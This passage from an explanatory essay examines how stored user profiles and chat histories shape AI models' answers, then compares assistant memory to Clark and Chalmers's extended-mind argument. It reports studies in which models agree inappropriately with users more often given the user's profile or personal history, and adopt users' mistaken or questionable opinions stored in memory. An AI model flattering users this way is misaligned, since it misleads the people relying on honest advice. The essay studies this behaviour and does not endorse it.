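| The user's raw history | Monday's conversation | Jain, Bensal, Bhattacharjee | +1.7 |

Every model agreed inappropriately more often with the user's own profile than with no profile. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The tone of the message had a larger effect than the profile did on average. The models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14 percent of those whose writers seemed open to it.

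Another user's profile had no significant effect, so the effect depends on what the profile contains. But another user's raw history raised inappropriate agreement by 2.2 points, slightly more than the user's own, while a long conversation about maths and science lowered it by 1.5 points. Personal conversation seems to make models more agreeable regardless of whose it is.

Comparing the profile with the raw history measures the effect of condensing conversations into notes. The profile had the larger effect here, but it also appeared closer to the question. When the researchers put the maths and science conversation between the profile and the question, the profile's effect fell from 7.0 to 3.9 points.

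Each message suited one invented user, and the other profile described someone as different as possible in age, gender, job, politics and ethnicity. Swapping the profiles therefore changed the subject matter as well as the person, which makes the difference in answers less clear as evidence of a personal effect.

In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured how replacing a user's history affected a model that sorted news articles into categories. The model used six earlier articles from the user's history, which the system compressed into eight vectors. Accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points with a random user's history, by 3.6 points with a similar user's, and by only 0.9 points with an artificial history made from other people's articles on matching topics. For users the system hadn't seen in training, accuracy was just 0.65 points higher with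 their own history than with a similar user's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Less Is Personal* (2026) reports that replacing a user's written profile with another user's on similar content hardly changed the quality of the output, which fell from 100.0 to 99.1 on an index. But the replacement profile did less to make the user's own text probable. The gain fell from 0.041 to 0.024 per token, so more than half of the original gain came from information that would also suit a similar user.

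An ideal test would therefore include a similar user's profile as well as a random one. In the jazz example, the profile of any other host who dislikes jazz should produce much the same playlist.

The measured effect of a profile can depend on how the model tested without one was trained. Romanova and colleagues found that removing the history from a model trained to use it lowered its score by 4.8 points, but a model trained without any history scored only 2.3 points below the one with history. The larger gap partly reflects how poorly a model performs without an input it was trained to use.

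### Where the profile is kept and where it acts

One reading of these experiments is that the user model is the stored text, because deleting the text removes its effect on the answers even though the weights stay the same. The opposite reading is that the user model is in the activations, because the text can affect an answer only after the model has turned it into activations.

In Friday's conversation, the note $m$ affects the answer $y$ through the activations $h$:

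$$m \rightarrow h \rightarrow y$$

Deleting the stored profile $m$ before the conversation changes $h$, and so changes the answer $y$. Both readings predict this, so experiments with and without a profile can't distinguish between them.

The readings apply to different questions, as changes to the note show. Suppose that on Tuesday, when no conversation is open, the host changes "dislikes jazz" to "loves jazz". The edit changes Friday's recommendations even though no activations about the host exist when it is made, because the text stores the information between conversations.

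Suppose the host deletes the note on Friday while the model is halfway through its reply. The reply still avoids jazz because the model keeps using the keys and values it already computed from the note. Within the conversation, the note acts through the model's activations. Steering experiments support this, since editing the internal user model had the same effect as stating the attribute in the text. Hu and colleagues found that models gave each token of retrieved memory more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. Attention scores are only a rough guide to influence, but these are consistent with the note affecting the whole reply.

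The profile text alone doesn't store everything needed to represent the user, because its effect also depends on weights that can interpret it. "Dislikes jazz" would be useless to a model that had never learned what jazz is.

People also disagree because they differ on what counts as part of the system. Xu and colleagues write that an agent may hold a user's preferences in its internal state or receive them as an external signal. Their "internal state" includes retrieved notes, so a note can be part of the agent without being part of the language model it is built around.

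### Otto's notebook

Philosophers had a similar argument about people long before chatbots stored notes about their users. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook, looks up the address and goes there too.

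Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga. If a process in someone's head would count as remembering, they see no good reason to exclude a process that plays the same role outside it. Otto therefore believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it.

Clark and Chalmers don't extend this to every piece of paper. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him and seldom acts without consulting it, can easily get at the information, and automatically trusts what he finds there. He also accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary.

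Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa make the main objection in "The Bounds of Cognition" (2001) and later work. They argue that a thing can interact closely with a mind without being part of it. Otto relies on his notebook, but the remembering happens in his brain when he reads it. They add that words on paper have meaning only because people give it to them, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own. They also argue that human memory has characteristic patterns that notebooks lack, such as the tendency to remember the beginning and end of a list best.

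Applied to an assistant, the objection resembles the claim that the user model is in the activations, because the note enters the processing only there. But the argument about meaning may not separate a note from activations, since someone who doubts that anything in a language model has meaning of its own would have to treat both the same way.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) follows the psychologist Donald Norman in treating an agent's memory as an external aid. A shopping list replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easier one of recognizing it, without improving the shopper's memory. Similarly, stored notes spare a model from having to reconstruct information it no longer has. The review cites Clark and Chalmers for the idea that the boundary between an agent and its environment is a design choice that affects performance, but it doesn't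 adopt their stronger claims about what a mind is.

Assistants' memories only partly meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions for counting external notes as part of a mind. The assistant corresponds to Otto, the man in their example who relies on a notebook, because the assistant is the one relying on the notes. The profile that ChatGPT inserted into ordinary conversations in 2025 was available almost as constantly as Otto's notebook. Gemini searches for personal information only when it predicts that this would help, and Claude's incognito chats leave the notes out.

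An assistant can easily access a note once it is in the context window, but the note may not get there. In the 2026 audit with invented users, ChatGPT often failed to produce details it had stored.

Assistants meet the condition of automatic trust more fully than the other conditions, often to the user's disadvantage. When Bensal and colleagues added a warning that memories might contain opinions or misconceptions, models using Mem0 still adopted the user's mistake on 26.5 percent of the moral questions, compared with 41 percent without the warning.

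Past acceptance is harder to judge. ChatGPT wrote nearly all the donated memories unprompted, so most users had never approved the wording. The assistant might count as having accepted the notes, since a language model wrote them. But a note such as "User thinks it's fine to read a partner's messages" can accurately record an opinion that the assistant argued against at the time. Otto can trust his notebook because he wrote down what he took to be true. An assistant that also treats its notes as true may later repeat the user's opinion as its own advice.
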